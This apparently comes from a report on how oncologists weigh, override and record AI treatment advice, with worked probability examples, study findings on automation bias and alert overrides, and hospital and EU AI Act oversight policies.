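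The rate of automation bias in this experiment depends heavily on how it is counted. Rosbach and colleagues counted it as a share of all 8,000 assisted diagnoses and got 1.7%. The rate was about 24% among cases in which the AI was wrong and the clinician had been right without it.

The same method would be hard to apply to a cancer treatment test. The knee researchers could check each diagnosis against surgery or an expert panel, so they knew when the AI had misled someone. No one can find out whether a particular man would have done better with hormone therapy than without it. A laboratory could still report results near a cutoff as uncertain, which would prompt the oncologist to rely on other evidence without hiding anything from the patient.

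### When doctors reject good advice

Doctors can also trust an algorithm too little, especially after seeing it make a mistake. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, a term Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced in 2015. They found that people who had watched a program make forecasting errors were less willing to rely on it, even if they had also seen it outperform a person.

One bad outcome could easily make an oncologist distrust a cancer test. Suppose an oncologist leaves out hormone therapy because of a negative test, and the patient's cancer later spreads. The oncologist may remember the case for years and doubt the next negative result. The men who skipped hormones and stayed well are easier to forget. But in Spratt and colleagues' trial, about 7% of men with a negative result had distant spread whether or not they received hormones, so one such patient is not evidence that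 the test failed.

Doctors in these experiments did reject correct advice, but the experiments don't show how often an earlier mistake was the reason. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, radiologists gave a different diagnosis from GPT-4 in 6% to 25% of the cases where it was right, depending on the type of explanation. Resistance was much stronger in Jacobs and colleagues' antidepressant experiment, where clinicians scored no better with mostly correct advice than with none. Rosbach and colleagues also describe the pathologists in their study as reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their own first estimates, whether or not the AI was right.

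Doctors can give advice too little weight without rejecting it. People typically move only about 30% of the way towards someone else's estimate, according to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite, although halfway would be reasonable if both estimates were equally good. The pathologists moved about halfway, and general practitioners in a study of AI-assisted cancer risk assessment moved 54% of the way on average. If the AI is much more accurate than the doctor, even halfway is too little. An oncologist also can't always compromise in this way. Two months of hormone therapy is halfway between four months and none, but neither the guideline nor the test recommends it.

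Showing doctors how an AI reached its answer may reduce this resistance. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians judged the outputs of two versions of an AI, a non-agentic one and an "agentic" one that used tools and showed its steps.

| | Agentic AI | Non-agentic AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Distrust of correct outputs** | 4.6% | 52.9% |
| **Trust in incorrect outputs** | 23.9% | 27.4% |

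Physicians accepted far more good advice from the agentic version and no more bad advice, which would make it a nearly ideal remedy if they behaved this way in practice. But they were ranking outputs by how willing they would be to rely on them, not treating patients. A correct output may have ranked low just because the physician preferred another.

A firmer tone might also help. *SimClinician* cites research in which assertive AI recommendations led to better results than cautious ones in tasks where the main danger was missing something. But a firm tone would also make a wrong recommendation more persuasive to an oncologist. Showing the evidence behind the test would be safer. An oncologist who doubts a negative result for hormone therapy can look at how men with that result fared with and without the therapy, which is better evidence than the memory of one patient.

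Some doctors may have good reason to defer more than others. Xu and colleagues found that deferential physicians had been less accurate before they saw the AI's advice, and they suggest tailoring the software to users who are prone to defer. But this result is hard to interpret because the study counted physicians as deferential if they were wrong about every photograph that the AI got wrong, even if they had ignored its advice. At an accuracy of 11.5%, most physicians would get two or three difficult photographs wrong even without seeing the AI's advice.

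### Does FDA authorisation change trust?

None of the experiments described here varied whether doctors believed the FDA had authorised the tool, so they can't show whether authorisation changes trust. Even if doctors said they trusted an authorised tool more, they might not treat its advice differently. In Gaube and colleagues' study, radiologists similarly gave AI advice lower ratings but still followed it.

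Researchers could test whether knowing that an AI is FDA-cleared changes oncologists' decisions by telling only a random half of them about the clearance. To test whether this knowledge improves their decisions, researchers would also have to give every oncologist some right and some wrong recommendations. If the oncologists who knew about the clearance accepted more of both, it would have increased their trust without making them more selective.

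Oncologists could take "FDA-authorised" to mean that the agency has checked the treatment advice. A longer description, "FDA-authorised to estimate the ten-year risk of distant spread", specifies what the agency reviewed. A third group could receive this description to test whether it stops oncologists from reading a risk estimate as a recommendation about hormone therapy.

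## When the two disagree, which is more likely to be right?

If an AI picks the right treatment for 85% of patients and an oncologist does so for 80%, the AI has about a 59% chance of being right when they disagree, not 85%. That chance can fall well below half for patients unlike those in the training data. Nobody appears to have measured these chances for an FDA-authorised cancer tool, so the calculations here use invented patients. Most of the evidence for checking them comes from studies of diagnosis and from comparisons of chatbots with tumour boards.

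### Conflicts among 1,000 patients

Suppose there are two possible treatments and exactly one is right for each patient. Let *p* be the share of patients for whom the AI picks the right one, and *q* the oncologist's share. Assume for now that their errors are independent, meaning the oncologist is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the AI is.

A conflict can arise in two ways. Either the AI is right and the oncologist wrong, which has probability *p*(1 − *q*), or the reverse, which has probability *q*(1 − *p*). The AI's chance of being right in a conflict is the first as a share of the two together:

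P(AI right given conflict) = *p*(1 − *q*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)]

With *p* = 0.85 and *q* = 0.80, this is 0.17 ÷ (0.17 + 0.12), or about 0.59. The table applies this to 1,000 patients and repeats the calculation for an AI that is right only 70% of the time.

| | AI 85% accurate | AI 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| **Both right** | 680 | 560 |
| **Only the AI right** | 170 | 140 |
| **Only the oncologist right** | 120 | 240 |
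| **Both wrong (so they agree)** | 30 | 60 |
| **Conflicts** | 290 | 380 |
| **AI right in a conflict** | 59% | 37% |
| **Right treatment if the oncologist always defers** | 850 | 700 |
| **Right treatment if the oncologist never defers** | 800 | 800 |
| **Right treatment if every conflict is resolved correctly** | 970 | 940 |

The AI's 85% accuracy includes 680 patients for whom the oncologist already agreed with it. In the 290 cases where they disagree, the AI is only modestly more likely to be right. Always deferring to it would give 50 more patients the right treatment than always following the oncologist. Resolving every disagreement correctly would raise that gain to 170.

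The second column could describe the same AI used on patients unlike those in its training data. If the oncologist's accuracy holds up, always deferring to the AI means 240 patients lose the right treatment and only 140 gain it, a net loss of 100. Under these assumptions, whichever of the two is more accurate is also more likely to be right in a conflict. But a published average may be a poor guide to accuracy on patients like this one, which is the accuracy that matters. Conflicts also rise from 290 to 380, so a clinic that starts disagreeing with its tool more often has a reason to check whether the tool suits its patients.

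*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in more than 41,000 real human decisions from ten datasets. Four datasets covered skin cancer or colonoscopy, and the others covered subjects such as fake reviews and deepfake videos. The AI was right in 77% of all cases. People and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases, and the AI was right in roughly 62% of those.

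People were not very good at telling which disagreements those were. They adopted the AI's answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and they were wrong, and kept their own right answer in 80% of the cases where the AI was wrong. An oncologist who behaved the same way with the 85% accurate AI would treat about 834 of the 1,000 patients correctly:

680 + 0.34 × 170 + 0.80 × 120 ≈ 834

That is better than ignoring the AI but worse than always deferring to it. With the 70% accurate AI, an equally stubborn oncologist would make about 800 correct decisions, compared with 700 from always deferring.

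When an AI is much more accurate than the doctor, rejecting its advice is usually a mistake. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians who rejected the AI's diagnosis reached the right one in only 33 of 104 cases. Even the professors were right in only 11 of the 26 cases where they rejected it. But these clinicians were diagnosing from a photograph, so they had little information that the AI lacked. An oncologist choosing a regimen usually has much more information that the AI lacks.

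### Errors that both sides make

The assumption that the doctor and the software make errors independently is convenient but probably wrong. Some patients are hard for anyone to assess, and both may rely on the same misleading biopsy.

Suppose the AI and the oncologist are still 85% and 80% accurate, but are both wrong about 100 of the 1,000 patients instead of 30. The AI alone is then wrong about 50 patients and the oncologist alone about 100, so they conflict over only 150 patients, and the AI is right in 67% of those conflicts. Shared errors therefore make the more accurate side more likely to be right in a conflict. But shared errors themselves produce no conflict, so even resolving every conflict correctly would get the right treatment to only 900 patients, down from 970.

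Berger and colleagues' data suggest that people and the AI tend to make errors on the same cases. Based on their averages, people working alone were right about 69% of the time. If their errors were independent of the AI's, they should have disagreed with it in about 40% of cases, but they disagreed in only a third. This is a rough check, because the averages combine very different tasks.

Shared errors also limit the value of a second opinion. Berger and colleagues used the recorded decisions to simulate a rule in which a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, settled each disagreement. Across the datasets, this rule was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice and letting them decide. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where the AI was right, but also in 53% of those where it was wrong.

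In the example of 1,000 patients, a colleague who was 80% accurate and made independent errors would raise the number of correct decisions to 912. A colleague who sided with the AI as often as the second person did in these datasets would raise it to only about 857, barely more than always deferring to the AI. A cancer specialist might well do better, since many of the people in the datasets were amateurs. In the simulation, skilled tiebreakers also gave better results, while consulting one of the weaker performers gave worse results than AI advice did.

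Chatbots and oncologists may share some errors in cancer care too, though the evidence is slight. *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* compared the chatbot with a tumour board on 30 cases. The chatbot was more likely to depart from the guideline when the board had also done so. Some of those departures may have been justified, so they can't all be counted as errors. Still, an oncologist whose plan matches a chatbot's should not treat the match as independent confirmation.

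A tool's training data affects how likely it is to repeat doctors' mistakes. Watson for Oncology learned from specialists' preferences, so it could repeat their errors. According to the FDA, ArteraAI Prostate learned from whether patients' cancer later spread or killed them, so it should be less likely to repeat doctors' habits. But if the biopsy needle missed the most aggressive part of a tumour, the pathologist's grade and the software's estimate will both be too favourable.

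### When more than one treatment is acceptable

In cancer care, both treatments may be reasonable, but the formula assumes that one is right and the other wrong. For *Heterogeneity of treatment preferences in the absence of guideline recommendations* (2025), Soff, Benz and colleagues asked certified colorectal cancer centres in Germany, Austria and Switzerland what their tumour boards would choose for patients described on paper. One was a 68-year-old whose colon cancer had grown through the bowel's outer surface but had not reached the lymph nodes. The guideline's only advice is that doctors should consider chemotherapy after surgery. Of the 123 centres that replied, 28% preferred a single type of drug, 39% a combination and 33% no chemotherapy.

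Two of these centres picked at random would disagree roughly two thirds of the time. Whichever of the three options an AI recommended, at least 61% of the centres would disagree with it, and that disagreement would be very little help in working out who had made a mistake. The centres mostly agreed when the evidence was clear, so a disagreement in one of those cases is a stronger sign that someone is wrong.

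Conflicts are also more common when there are more options. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0* describes a comparison of ChatGPT-5 with a tumour board on 179 patients with stage II colon cancer. They agreed on 70.4% of patients when the choice was between observation, a single drug and a combination, but on 91.1% when the only question was whether to give chemotherapy. So about 70% of the disagreements were over which chemotherapy to use. With three or more options, the AI and the oncologist can disagree and both be wrong.

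This happened in 28 of the 147 conflicts in the blinded Thai comparison of Watson with doctors. Only 66 of the 147 had exactly one acceptable treatment, which is what the formula assumes.

Disagreement among experts also makes accuracy figures harder to interpret. Researchers often count the majority opinion of a group of experts as the right answer. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) calculates that an expert with a 60% chance of choosing the majority answer in each case will almost certainly match it in at least 50 of 100 cases, but has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of matching it in more than 80. An AI trained to predict the majority answer could beat every individual expert on this test without choosing better treatments. An oncologist should therefore find out how the right answer was defined before using an accuracy figure for *p* or *q* in the formula.

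### Is the tool accurate for this patient?

The three FDA-authorised cancer tools estimate risk and do not choose treatments, so none comes with a value of *p*. But an oncologist can check whether the estimates were accurate in similar patients.

For some patients there is very little evidence. In Innolitics's copy of the FDA summary for ArteraAI Prostate, the ten-year risk of distant spread in the low category was 9.0% for African American men and 2.9% for everyone else. The 9.0% figure is based on two cases of spread among 36 men, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.3% to 26.3%. The difference could easily be due to chance, but an oncologist treating an African American man in the low category can't be confident that his risk is close to the overall figure of 3.3%.

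Treatment also changes over time. The risk estimates in a sample report from Artera's laboratory test are based on 1,236 men who had radiotherapy, some with hormone therapy or chemotherapy, between 1992 and 2009, and men treated today may do better. Many other tools are based on a narrower group of patients. In *Artificial Intelligence in Tumor Evolution*, Espinosa-Sánchez and Carnero (2026) warn that developers train and validate most cancer models at a single institution, so it is uncertain how well they will work elsewhere.

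An AI's errors can also be mostly in one direction. In the colon cancer comparison, most disagreements arose because ChatGPT-5 recommended more treatment than the board did, and *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0* reports the same tendency in gynaecological cancers. Suppose that in the 290 conflicts, the AI's 170 right recommendations are split evenly between more and less treatment than the oncologist planned, but 100 of its 120 wrong ones are for more. The AI is then right in 46% of the conflicts where it recommends more treatment and 81% of those where it recommends less. An oncologist who knows that an AI has such a tendency should give its recommendation more weight when it goes the other way.

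An AI system can give different recommendations for the same case. Asoglu, Kose and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Concordance of a Large Language Model (ChatGPT-5)*, entered 242 gynaecological cancer cases into the chatbot three times on the same day. It gave the same core recommendation all three times in only 37.2% of cases. Two oncologists who didn't know the source of each recommendation rated the chatbot's at about 90 out of 100 on average, compared with 94 for the tumour board's. A high average rating therefore doesn't mean the chatbot would give the same recommendation if asked again.

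ArteraAI Prostate's algorithm is fixed, but a rescan can still move a borderline patient into another category, as with the breast tool. Seven of 52 samples changed category, though the researchers had deliberately included some near the cutoffs.

### What each side knows

ArteraAI Breast uses slide images, age, tumour size and lymph node status, according to the FDA. It has no information about a woman's frailty, her other illnesses or what she wants. The oncologist knows these things, but can't read the pattern the software uses in the slides. A pathologist can grade the tumour, but that doesn't reproduce the software's analysis.

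An oncologist with a reason for the original plan should therefore ask whether the software has already taken that reason into account.

| Oncologist's reason | Does ArteraAI Breast use it? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The cancer has reached a lymph node, so the risk must be higher than the estimate | Yes | Raising the estimate for this would count the lymph node twice |
| The tumour looks aggressive under the microscope | Probably in part, through the slides | A weak reason to reject a low estimate |
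| Heart failure makes chemotherapy dangerous for her | No | Can justify omitting chemotherapy even if the risk is high |
| She would accept chemotherapy only for a large benefit | No | Helps decide what to do about the risk, but does not change the estimate |

This check could resolve many conflicts, and it takes only one question, which an oncologist can answer without understanding how the software works. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the oncologist's plan depends on information the software lacks in 100 of the 290 conflicts, and that the oncologist is right in 75 of them. The AI must then be right in 145 of the other 190. An oncologist who kept the plan in the first group and followed the AI in the second would treat 900 of the 1,000 patients correctly, compared with 850 by always deferring to the AI.

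*AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0* reports that tumour boards have overruled AI because of facts it had not been given, such as side effects of earlier treatment. Even a board may not know what the patient will accept. In *Adherence to Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations and Its Association with Survival*, 52 of 458 colorectal cancer patients received treatment that differed from their board's recommendation, most often because of the patient's preference (23 cases).

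Oncologists can still misuse extra information, though. One may overestimate a patient's frailty after a bad experience with someone else. A reason based on that information should be specific enough for a colleague to check, such as a heart scan or a record of nerve damage from earlier chemotherapy. A general feeling that this patient is different is a much weaker reason, because an oncologist could feel that way about any patient.

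### Why a risk estimate does not choose a treatment

Even a perfectly accurate risk estimate leaves out how much a treatment would help and how much harm it would do. The FDA summary gives a ten-year risk of distant spread of 28.1% for men in ArteraAI Prostate's high category and 3.3% for those in the low one. Suppose an additional drug would cut that risk by 30% in both groups:

gain = risk × relative reduction

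High category: 28.1% × 0.30 ≈ 8.4 percentage points

Low category: 3.3% × 0.30 ≈ 1.0 percentage point

Doctors would have to treat about 12 men in the high category to prevent one case of spread within ten years, and about 100 in the low category. Whether treating either group is worthwhile depends on the drug, including whether it causes a lasting harm that patients consider as bad as distant spread.

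| Share of men harmed by the drug | High category (gain of 8.4 points) | Low category (gain of 1.0 point) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Treat | Treat |
| 3% | Treat | Don't treat |
| 10% | Don't treat | Don't treat |

The software would give the same two estimates in every row. An oncologist might therefore agree entirely with the estimate for a frail man in the high-risk category and still plan to omit the drug, if the man's chance of serious harm from it is 10%.

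The gains are uncertain even if the 30% is right, because the confidence intervals for the two risks run from 19.4% to 37.5% and from 1.8% to 5.6%. Those ranges would put the gains at 5.8 to 11.3 points and 0.5 to 1.7 points. About 41% of the men in the study had surgery, 36% were on active surveillance and 23% had radiotherapy with or without hormones, so the 28.1% is not the risk for an untreated man. The calculation makes sense only for a treatment added to similar care.

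A single category can also include patients with very different risks. In the FDA's summary for ArteraAI Breast, the ten-year risk of distant spread was 13.1% for women in the lower part of the high category and 27.7% for those in the upper part. The same 30% reduction would lower those risks by 3.9 and 8.3 percentage points, so two women with a "high" result could reasonably make different choices about the same drug.

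The weakest assumption in multiplying a patient's risk by a drug's average effect is that the drug reduces risk by the same proportion in everyone. In the trial behind Artera's hormone therapy test, hormone therapy cut the risk of distant spread by 72% among men with a positive result but by only 7% among men with a negative one. Assuming a 30% reduction for both groups would have predicted gains of 4.3 and 2.2 percentage points, but the observed gains were about 10.5 and 0.5. If a validated predictive result exists for the treatment, it is a better basis for the decision than an estimate that uses the average effect.

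### Questions to ask before changing or keeping the plan

Cardiologists in *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* most often said they would order more tests if an AI contradicted them about heart disease. Others would seek a second opinion or look again at the patient's records. For an oncologist, another test is worth the delay only if it could help answer one of these questions:

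1. **Are the inputs correct, and would the result repeat?** Check the patient's details and which slides the laboratory used. If a score is near a cutoff, or a chatbot changes its answer when asked again, the disagreement is weak evidence against the plan.
2. **What does the output actually claim?** It may be a risk, a predicted benefit or a regimen. A high risk estimate conflicts with a plan to omit a drug only if the drug would reduce that risk by enough to matter.
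3. **Has anyone tested the tool on patients like this one?** In the example, the AI's chance of being right in a conflict fell from 59% to 37% when its accuracy fell from 85% to 70%. Find out, too, whether the tool tends to recommend too much treatment or too little.
4. **Does the plan depend on something the software did not have?** If so, the oncologist may have good grounds to keep it. If the plan depends only on facts that the software already used, the oncologist needs a reason to think the software weighed them badly.
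5. **Could both treatments be acceptable?** If the guideline leaves the choice open and specialists are divided, finding out who is right may be impossible. The patient's preferences should then carry more weight than either recommendation.
6. **How large is the expected gain for this patient, and what harm might the treatment do?** Work out the gain in percentage points, using evidence about the treatment itself. For a frail patient, the harm may be greater than it was in the trial.
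7. **What would a colleague choose without seeing either answer?** If the colleague is 80% accurate and makes independent errors, the AI is right in 85% of the conflicts where the colleague sides with it. The oncologist is right in 74% of those where the colleague backs the original plan. A colleague who has already heard the AI's recommendation provides much weaker evidence.

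## How are overrides made, recorded and reviewed?

With most cancer AI tools, an oncologist can override the output by carrying out the original plan, so an override may not appear in the patient's record. Cancer centres keep better records when doctors depart from treatment pathways, which are sets of preferred regimens that specialist committees choose for each type and stage of cancer. At two large US centres, reviewers accepted about 99% of these departures. Much of the evidence in this section comes from pathways and from medication alerts, which warn prescribers about problems such as drug interactions. Both usually apply fixed rules rather than AI. The evidence on AI is mainly policies, proposals and interviews.

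### From the output to the order

A treatment decision that involves AI usually goes through these steps:

1. The output reaches the oncologist, as a laboratory report or a message in the electronic health record.
2. The oncologist accepts it, changes part of it or rejects it.
3. The oncologist orders a treatment.
4. The hospital may ask for a reason if the order differs from the recommendation.
5. A colleague or committee may review the decision, before or after treatment starts.

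The second step often has no clear yes-or-no answer. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites a study in which intensive-care clinicians ignored, relied on, considered or negotiated with an AI's sepsis advice. An oncologist who responds to a negative hormone therapy result by planning four months of hormones instead of six has taken only part of the advice. The breast cancer tool that Colliver and colleagues propose would also let the oncologist correct the tumour's grade and get a new recommendation. Unless the record also kept the original recommendation, the correction would look like agreement.

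The tool's connection to the ordering system determines what happens if the oncologist does nothing. For the 70-year-old man with prostate cancer, the negative result arrives as a report and changes no orders, so he gets the hormone therapy as planned unless his oncologist changes the order. If the software instead filled in the order, it would leave out the hormones, and the oncologist would have to add them back to keep the original plan.

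Some cancer centres already link recommendations to orders. HMP Global Learning Network's *Reviewing a Decade of Oncology Pathways* reports a 2023 survey of nine insurers, software vendors and large practices. Six had built pathways into the health record, and in most of those the doctor's selection transferred to the treatment order. The doctor still has to select a regimen, but one listed in the pathway is easier to order than an unlisted one. *Teams, Tools, Processes and Resources to Manage Oncologic Clinical Decision Support* (Bosserman, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 400 treatments had no ready-made order at City of Hope, a US cancer centre with sites in several states. Clinicians and pharmacists there spent time building missing orders themselves.

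There are strong safety reasons to use ready-made orders. Bosserman and colleagues cite a project in which computerised ordering cut chemotherapy prescription errors from 3.34% to 0.40%. A hospital can keep that benefit and avoid favouring the AI's choice by building equally convenient orders for the other reasonable regimens.

Missing information needs similar care, because software can easily treat a blank as a result and base a recommendation on it. *Operationalizing clinical artificial intelligence through secure FHIR pipelines* proposes hospital software that would tell staff when an AI assessment is unavailable instead of showing a low risk or reusing an old score. Oncology software that cannot find a biomarker result should likewise ask for it rather than treat the patient as negative.

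### Departures from treatment pathways

A pathway is usually narrower than a guideline. For the man with prostate cancer, the guideline offers surgery or radiotherapy with hormones, while a pathway might name one preferred form of radiotherapy. So a doctor can depart from the pathway and still follow the guideline.

At UPMC, a hospital system based in Pittsburgh, doctors enter each treatment decision into an online tool. If the choice is off the pathway, the tool sends it to another doctor for review, usually with a ruling within two days. UPMC's *Peer Review Encourages Physician Compliance with Evidence-Based Cancer Treatment Plans* (2016) reports on 6,965 radiotherapy decisions made at 22 sites in 2015. Doctors chose an off-pathway treatment in 605 of them (8.7%), for these reasons:

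| Reason for leaving the pathway | Share of departures |
|---|---|
| The patient was in poor health and did not warrant aggressive treatment | 53.2% |
| The patient was doing better than expected and wanted more aggressive treatment | 17.1% |
| The doctor disagreed with the pathway for some other reason | 14.9% |
| The patient refused the standard treatment | 13.8% |
| The treatment cost too much | 1.0% |

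Doctors departed from the pathway mostly because of the patient's health or wishes, which a tool that analyses only slides would have no data on. They disagreed with the pathway for other reasons in about 90 decisions, or 1.3% of the total.

Reviewers approved more than 99% of the departures, so they turned down six at most. The doctors may have departed only for good reasons, or the reviewers may have been reluctant to refuse a colleague. The prospect of a review may also have discouraged some departures, including justified ones. No one reviewed the other 6,360 decisions in this way. Giving the standard regimen to a patient who was too frail for it counted as compliance.

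Roswell Park Comprehensive Cancer Center in Buffalo, New York, reviews departures from treatment pathways after the decision. HMP Global Learning Network describes the process, based on a talk by Stephen Edge, who helped run it. The doctor picks a reason from a list and must also explain it in free text. A team led by senior nurses then checks whether the medical record supports the explanation. If the reason is still unclear, the team refers the case to the treating oncologist or a multidisciplinary group. About 3% to 5% of the time, the doctor has navigated the software wrongly and recorded a pathway treatment as a departure.

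Edge's team studied 2,997 decisions made over a year. According to AJMC's *Study Finds Almost All Deviations From Clinical Pathways Were Justified*, doctors followed the pathway in 87% of decisions about treatment before or after surgery and 78% of those about metastatic cancer. Common reasons for departing from it were side effects from an earlier treatment, other illnesses, and new drugs that the pathway did not yet include. As at UPMC, the hospital was judging its own doctors, and it found only 1% of the departures unjustified, which would be roughly four to seven decisions.

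Many programmes aim for doctors to follow the pathway in 80% to 85% of cases, but Edge calls any such target arbitrary because nobody has validated one. The Roswell Park team also warns that paying doctors for high compliance could harm patients who need a different treatment. The American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) has published a review that recommends pathway reports reflect valid departures. City of Hope expects about 80% agreement. Linda Bosserman, one of its medical directors, said it requires data entry but does not require doctors to follow the pathway.

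A departure from a pathway is an override only if the doctor knew what the pathway recommended. *Payer-Led Clinical Pathways in Oncology* (Norden, 2026) discusses a programme in which a health insurer offered practices $350 per patient per month for following its pathways. Only 64% of 17,293 patients (a cohort size reported by AJMC) received a pathway treatment. But insurers' pathways are often outside the ordering system, so some of the doctors may not have known which treatment was on the list. Norden also cites an older estimate that practices may face as many as eight pathway systems at once. If two of them recommend different regimens, following one means departing from the other.

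Norden works for a company that advises insurers to use national guidelines instead of their own pathways, so he has a stake in this criticism. But the problem applies to AI too. A hospital that compares AI reports with later orders would count an override whenever the two differed, even if the oncologist never opened the report.

### Why a high override rate can be a good sign

Doctors override medication alerts far more often than they depart from treatment pathways. Across the 23 studies reviewed in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%, and reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. The share judged appropriate varies so widely because it depends on the alert as well as the doctor.

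*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* examined 382 alerts for 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, and found that only 7.3% were clinically relevant. Suppose two doctors each see 1,000 alerts with the same share of relevant ones. One reads every alert and judges it correctly, while the other dismisses them all.

| | Careful doctor | Doctor who dismisses everything |
|---|---|---|
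| **Override rate** | 92.7% | 100% |
| **Overrides that were appropriate** | 100% | 92.7% |
| **Relevant warnings followed** | 73 | 0 |

Two doctors can have override rates only about seven percentage points apart even if one follows every useful warning and the other follows none. EHRIntelligence reports a real case like the second doctor's, in which doctors overrode all 37,100 alerts that suggested changing a dose. Reviewers judged 90.5% of those overrides appropriate, and only 12.5% of the alerts had been appropriate.

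Doctors can override fewer alerts and still make worse decisions. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* studied warnings about drugs and kidney function. Doctors overrode 78.2% of them, but reviewers considered only 29.4% of a sample of 289 overrides appropriate. A hospital that ranks alert systems by override rate alone could therefore investigate the wrong doctors first.

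Doctors who override alerts most often are not necessarily careless. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers examined overrides of drug interaction alerts by the 62 primary care providers with the highest override rates and judged 68.2% of those overrides appropriate.

Overrides can do harm even when most are appropriate. Researchers reviewed 2,448 overrides in six intensive-care units and judged 81.6% appropriate and about 450 inappropriate, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Inappropriate overriding of EHR alerts linked to 6-fold increase in adverse events*. CRICO, a medical malpractice insurer, reports that the inappropriate overrides were six times as likely as the appropriate ones to be associated with actual or potential harm from a drug.

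Poor alerts can also cause bad overrides. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that repeated false alarms make overriding a habit, so doctors miss the alerts that matter. Some false alarms come from basic design faults. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that fires when a physician starts checking a new patient's medicines before the pharmacist has finished. Oncologists see AI treatment advice much less often than prescribers see alerts, so habitual overriding is probably less of a danger for now.

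Alerts based on a patient's genes more closely resemble a cancer test. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings that a patient's genes could slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 37% of them overall, 4% in emergency care and 52% in family and internal medicine. Much of the variation may come from what clinicians knew about the patient. They overrode 60% of alerts for patients who had taken such a painkiller before and about 4% of the others. Having taken one without trouble is a sensible reason to continue, though it does not rule out later harm.

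In the same study, clinicians overrode 43% of alerts about painkillers ordered from a standard set, compared with 37% of the rest. They may have been reluctant to alter a prepared set, but the two groups of patients may also have differed.

A recorded override does not always mean that the doctor rejected the advice. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* studied an alert about treating high blood pressure in people with kidney disease. In 650 of the 742 recorded overrides, the reason given was that the doctor would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Those doctors were postponing a decision. Doctors who disagreed with the advice sometimes said so in a free-text comment. Similarly, an oncologist who delays hormone therapy while a laboratory rechecks the slides has not yet rejected the recommendation.

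### What cancer practices and hospitals ask of doctors

Johnetta Blakely, an executive at Tennessee Oncology, says that physicians there review high-stakes orders and make the final click. In an interview for *Keeping Physicians in Charge of Oncology AI* (Gallagher and Blakely, 2026), she described this as a strong personal conviction, saying, "If my name is on an order, it's my responsibility." She allows AI to help with documentation and decision support but would never let an AI agent place orders for her.

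*AI Is a Copilot, Not a Decision Maker, Oncology Panel Says* (Gallagher, 2026) reports on a panel at an autumn conference. Puneeth Indurlal of the American Oncology Network said he would not adopt a tool unless he could trace how it reached a recommendation. Samyukta Mullangi of OpenEvidence, which makes a medical search tool, was more open to letting AI act on its own. She thought this could be justified for valuable, low-risk tasks, such as checking in with patients daily or adjusting a drug's dose under a set protocol.

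The software can't treat a patient until a doctor approves the order with a final click. This doesn't prevent over-reliance, because a doctor can approve a wrong order as easily as a right one. The click also doesn't record whether the doctor had a different plan beforehand.

The American Medical Association (AMA) holds that a qualified human should generally be able to intervene in or override an AI's output in medical decisions. Its policy, reprinted in *Medical Staff Oversight of Hospital Augmented Intelligence* (Gold, 2026), defines that person as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI. The generalists who followed Watson's recommendations at a Mongolian hospital with no oncologists would probably not qualify. The AMA also wants the medical record to show when AI directly affected a decision, without adding to doctors' administrative work. This record-keeping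 policy applies whether or not the doctor agreed with the AI.

Gold's own proposal, submitted to an AMA section in April 2026, goes further. It would recommend regular physician-led meetings to review the outcomes of every patient whose care involved AI recommendations. The meetings would cover accepted advice as well as overrides, but they could become unmanageable once AI contributes to most patients' care.

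*The AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (Kansas Health Institute, 2026) lists rules that hospitals can choose from. One requires clinicians to document when and how AI informed a decision, and others require peer review of adverse events involving some AI tools. The template also includes a sentence for the medical record stating that the decision "was made independently by the attending physician based on full clinical assessment".

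A standard sentence like that is quick to add, but it leaves out what the doctor planned before seeing the output and whether that plan matched the output. It could also be untrue. If an oncologist drops hormone therapy because of a test, the decision was not independent of the test, and a record stating that it was will mislead anyone who reviews the case.

*Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward* describes a hospital in Shenzhen, China, that uses AI for traditional Chinese medicine. A physician there can accept the AI's assessment, modify it and record a reason, or reject it and write a new assessment. The system logs every override automatically. Nurses can reject routine task suggestions but must consult a physician before overriding advice on diagnosis or treatment.

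Some guidance assigns part of the work to the institution. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (Robertson and Cohen, 2026) explains that the Joint Commission, the main US hospital accreditor, and the Coalition for Health AI advise hospitals to set up AI committees and test models on local patients. The American Medical Informatics Association's *Proposed Policy Positions* argues that having a clinician check the output is not enough, because the clinician has limited information during a single encounter. Someone also has to monitor the tool's performance over time. A hospital that pooled its records could notice that a test often fails in one group of patients, while a single oncologist might see too few conflicts to notice this.

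### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will require that doctors be able to override high-risk AI. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case. Under Article 26(2), the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

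A test that arrives as a report easily meets the requirement that a doctor be able to disregard it. Making doctors aware of automation bias is harder, since even physicians trained in AI did worse when ChatGPT's advice was wrong. *The EU AI Act*, a 2026 guide for healthcare facilities, recommends structured override protocols to support this awareness. It presents them as good practice, but Article 14 does not require doctors to record a reason for each override.

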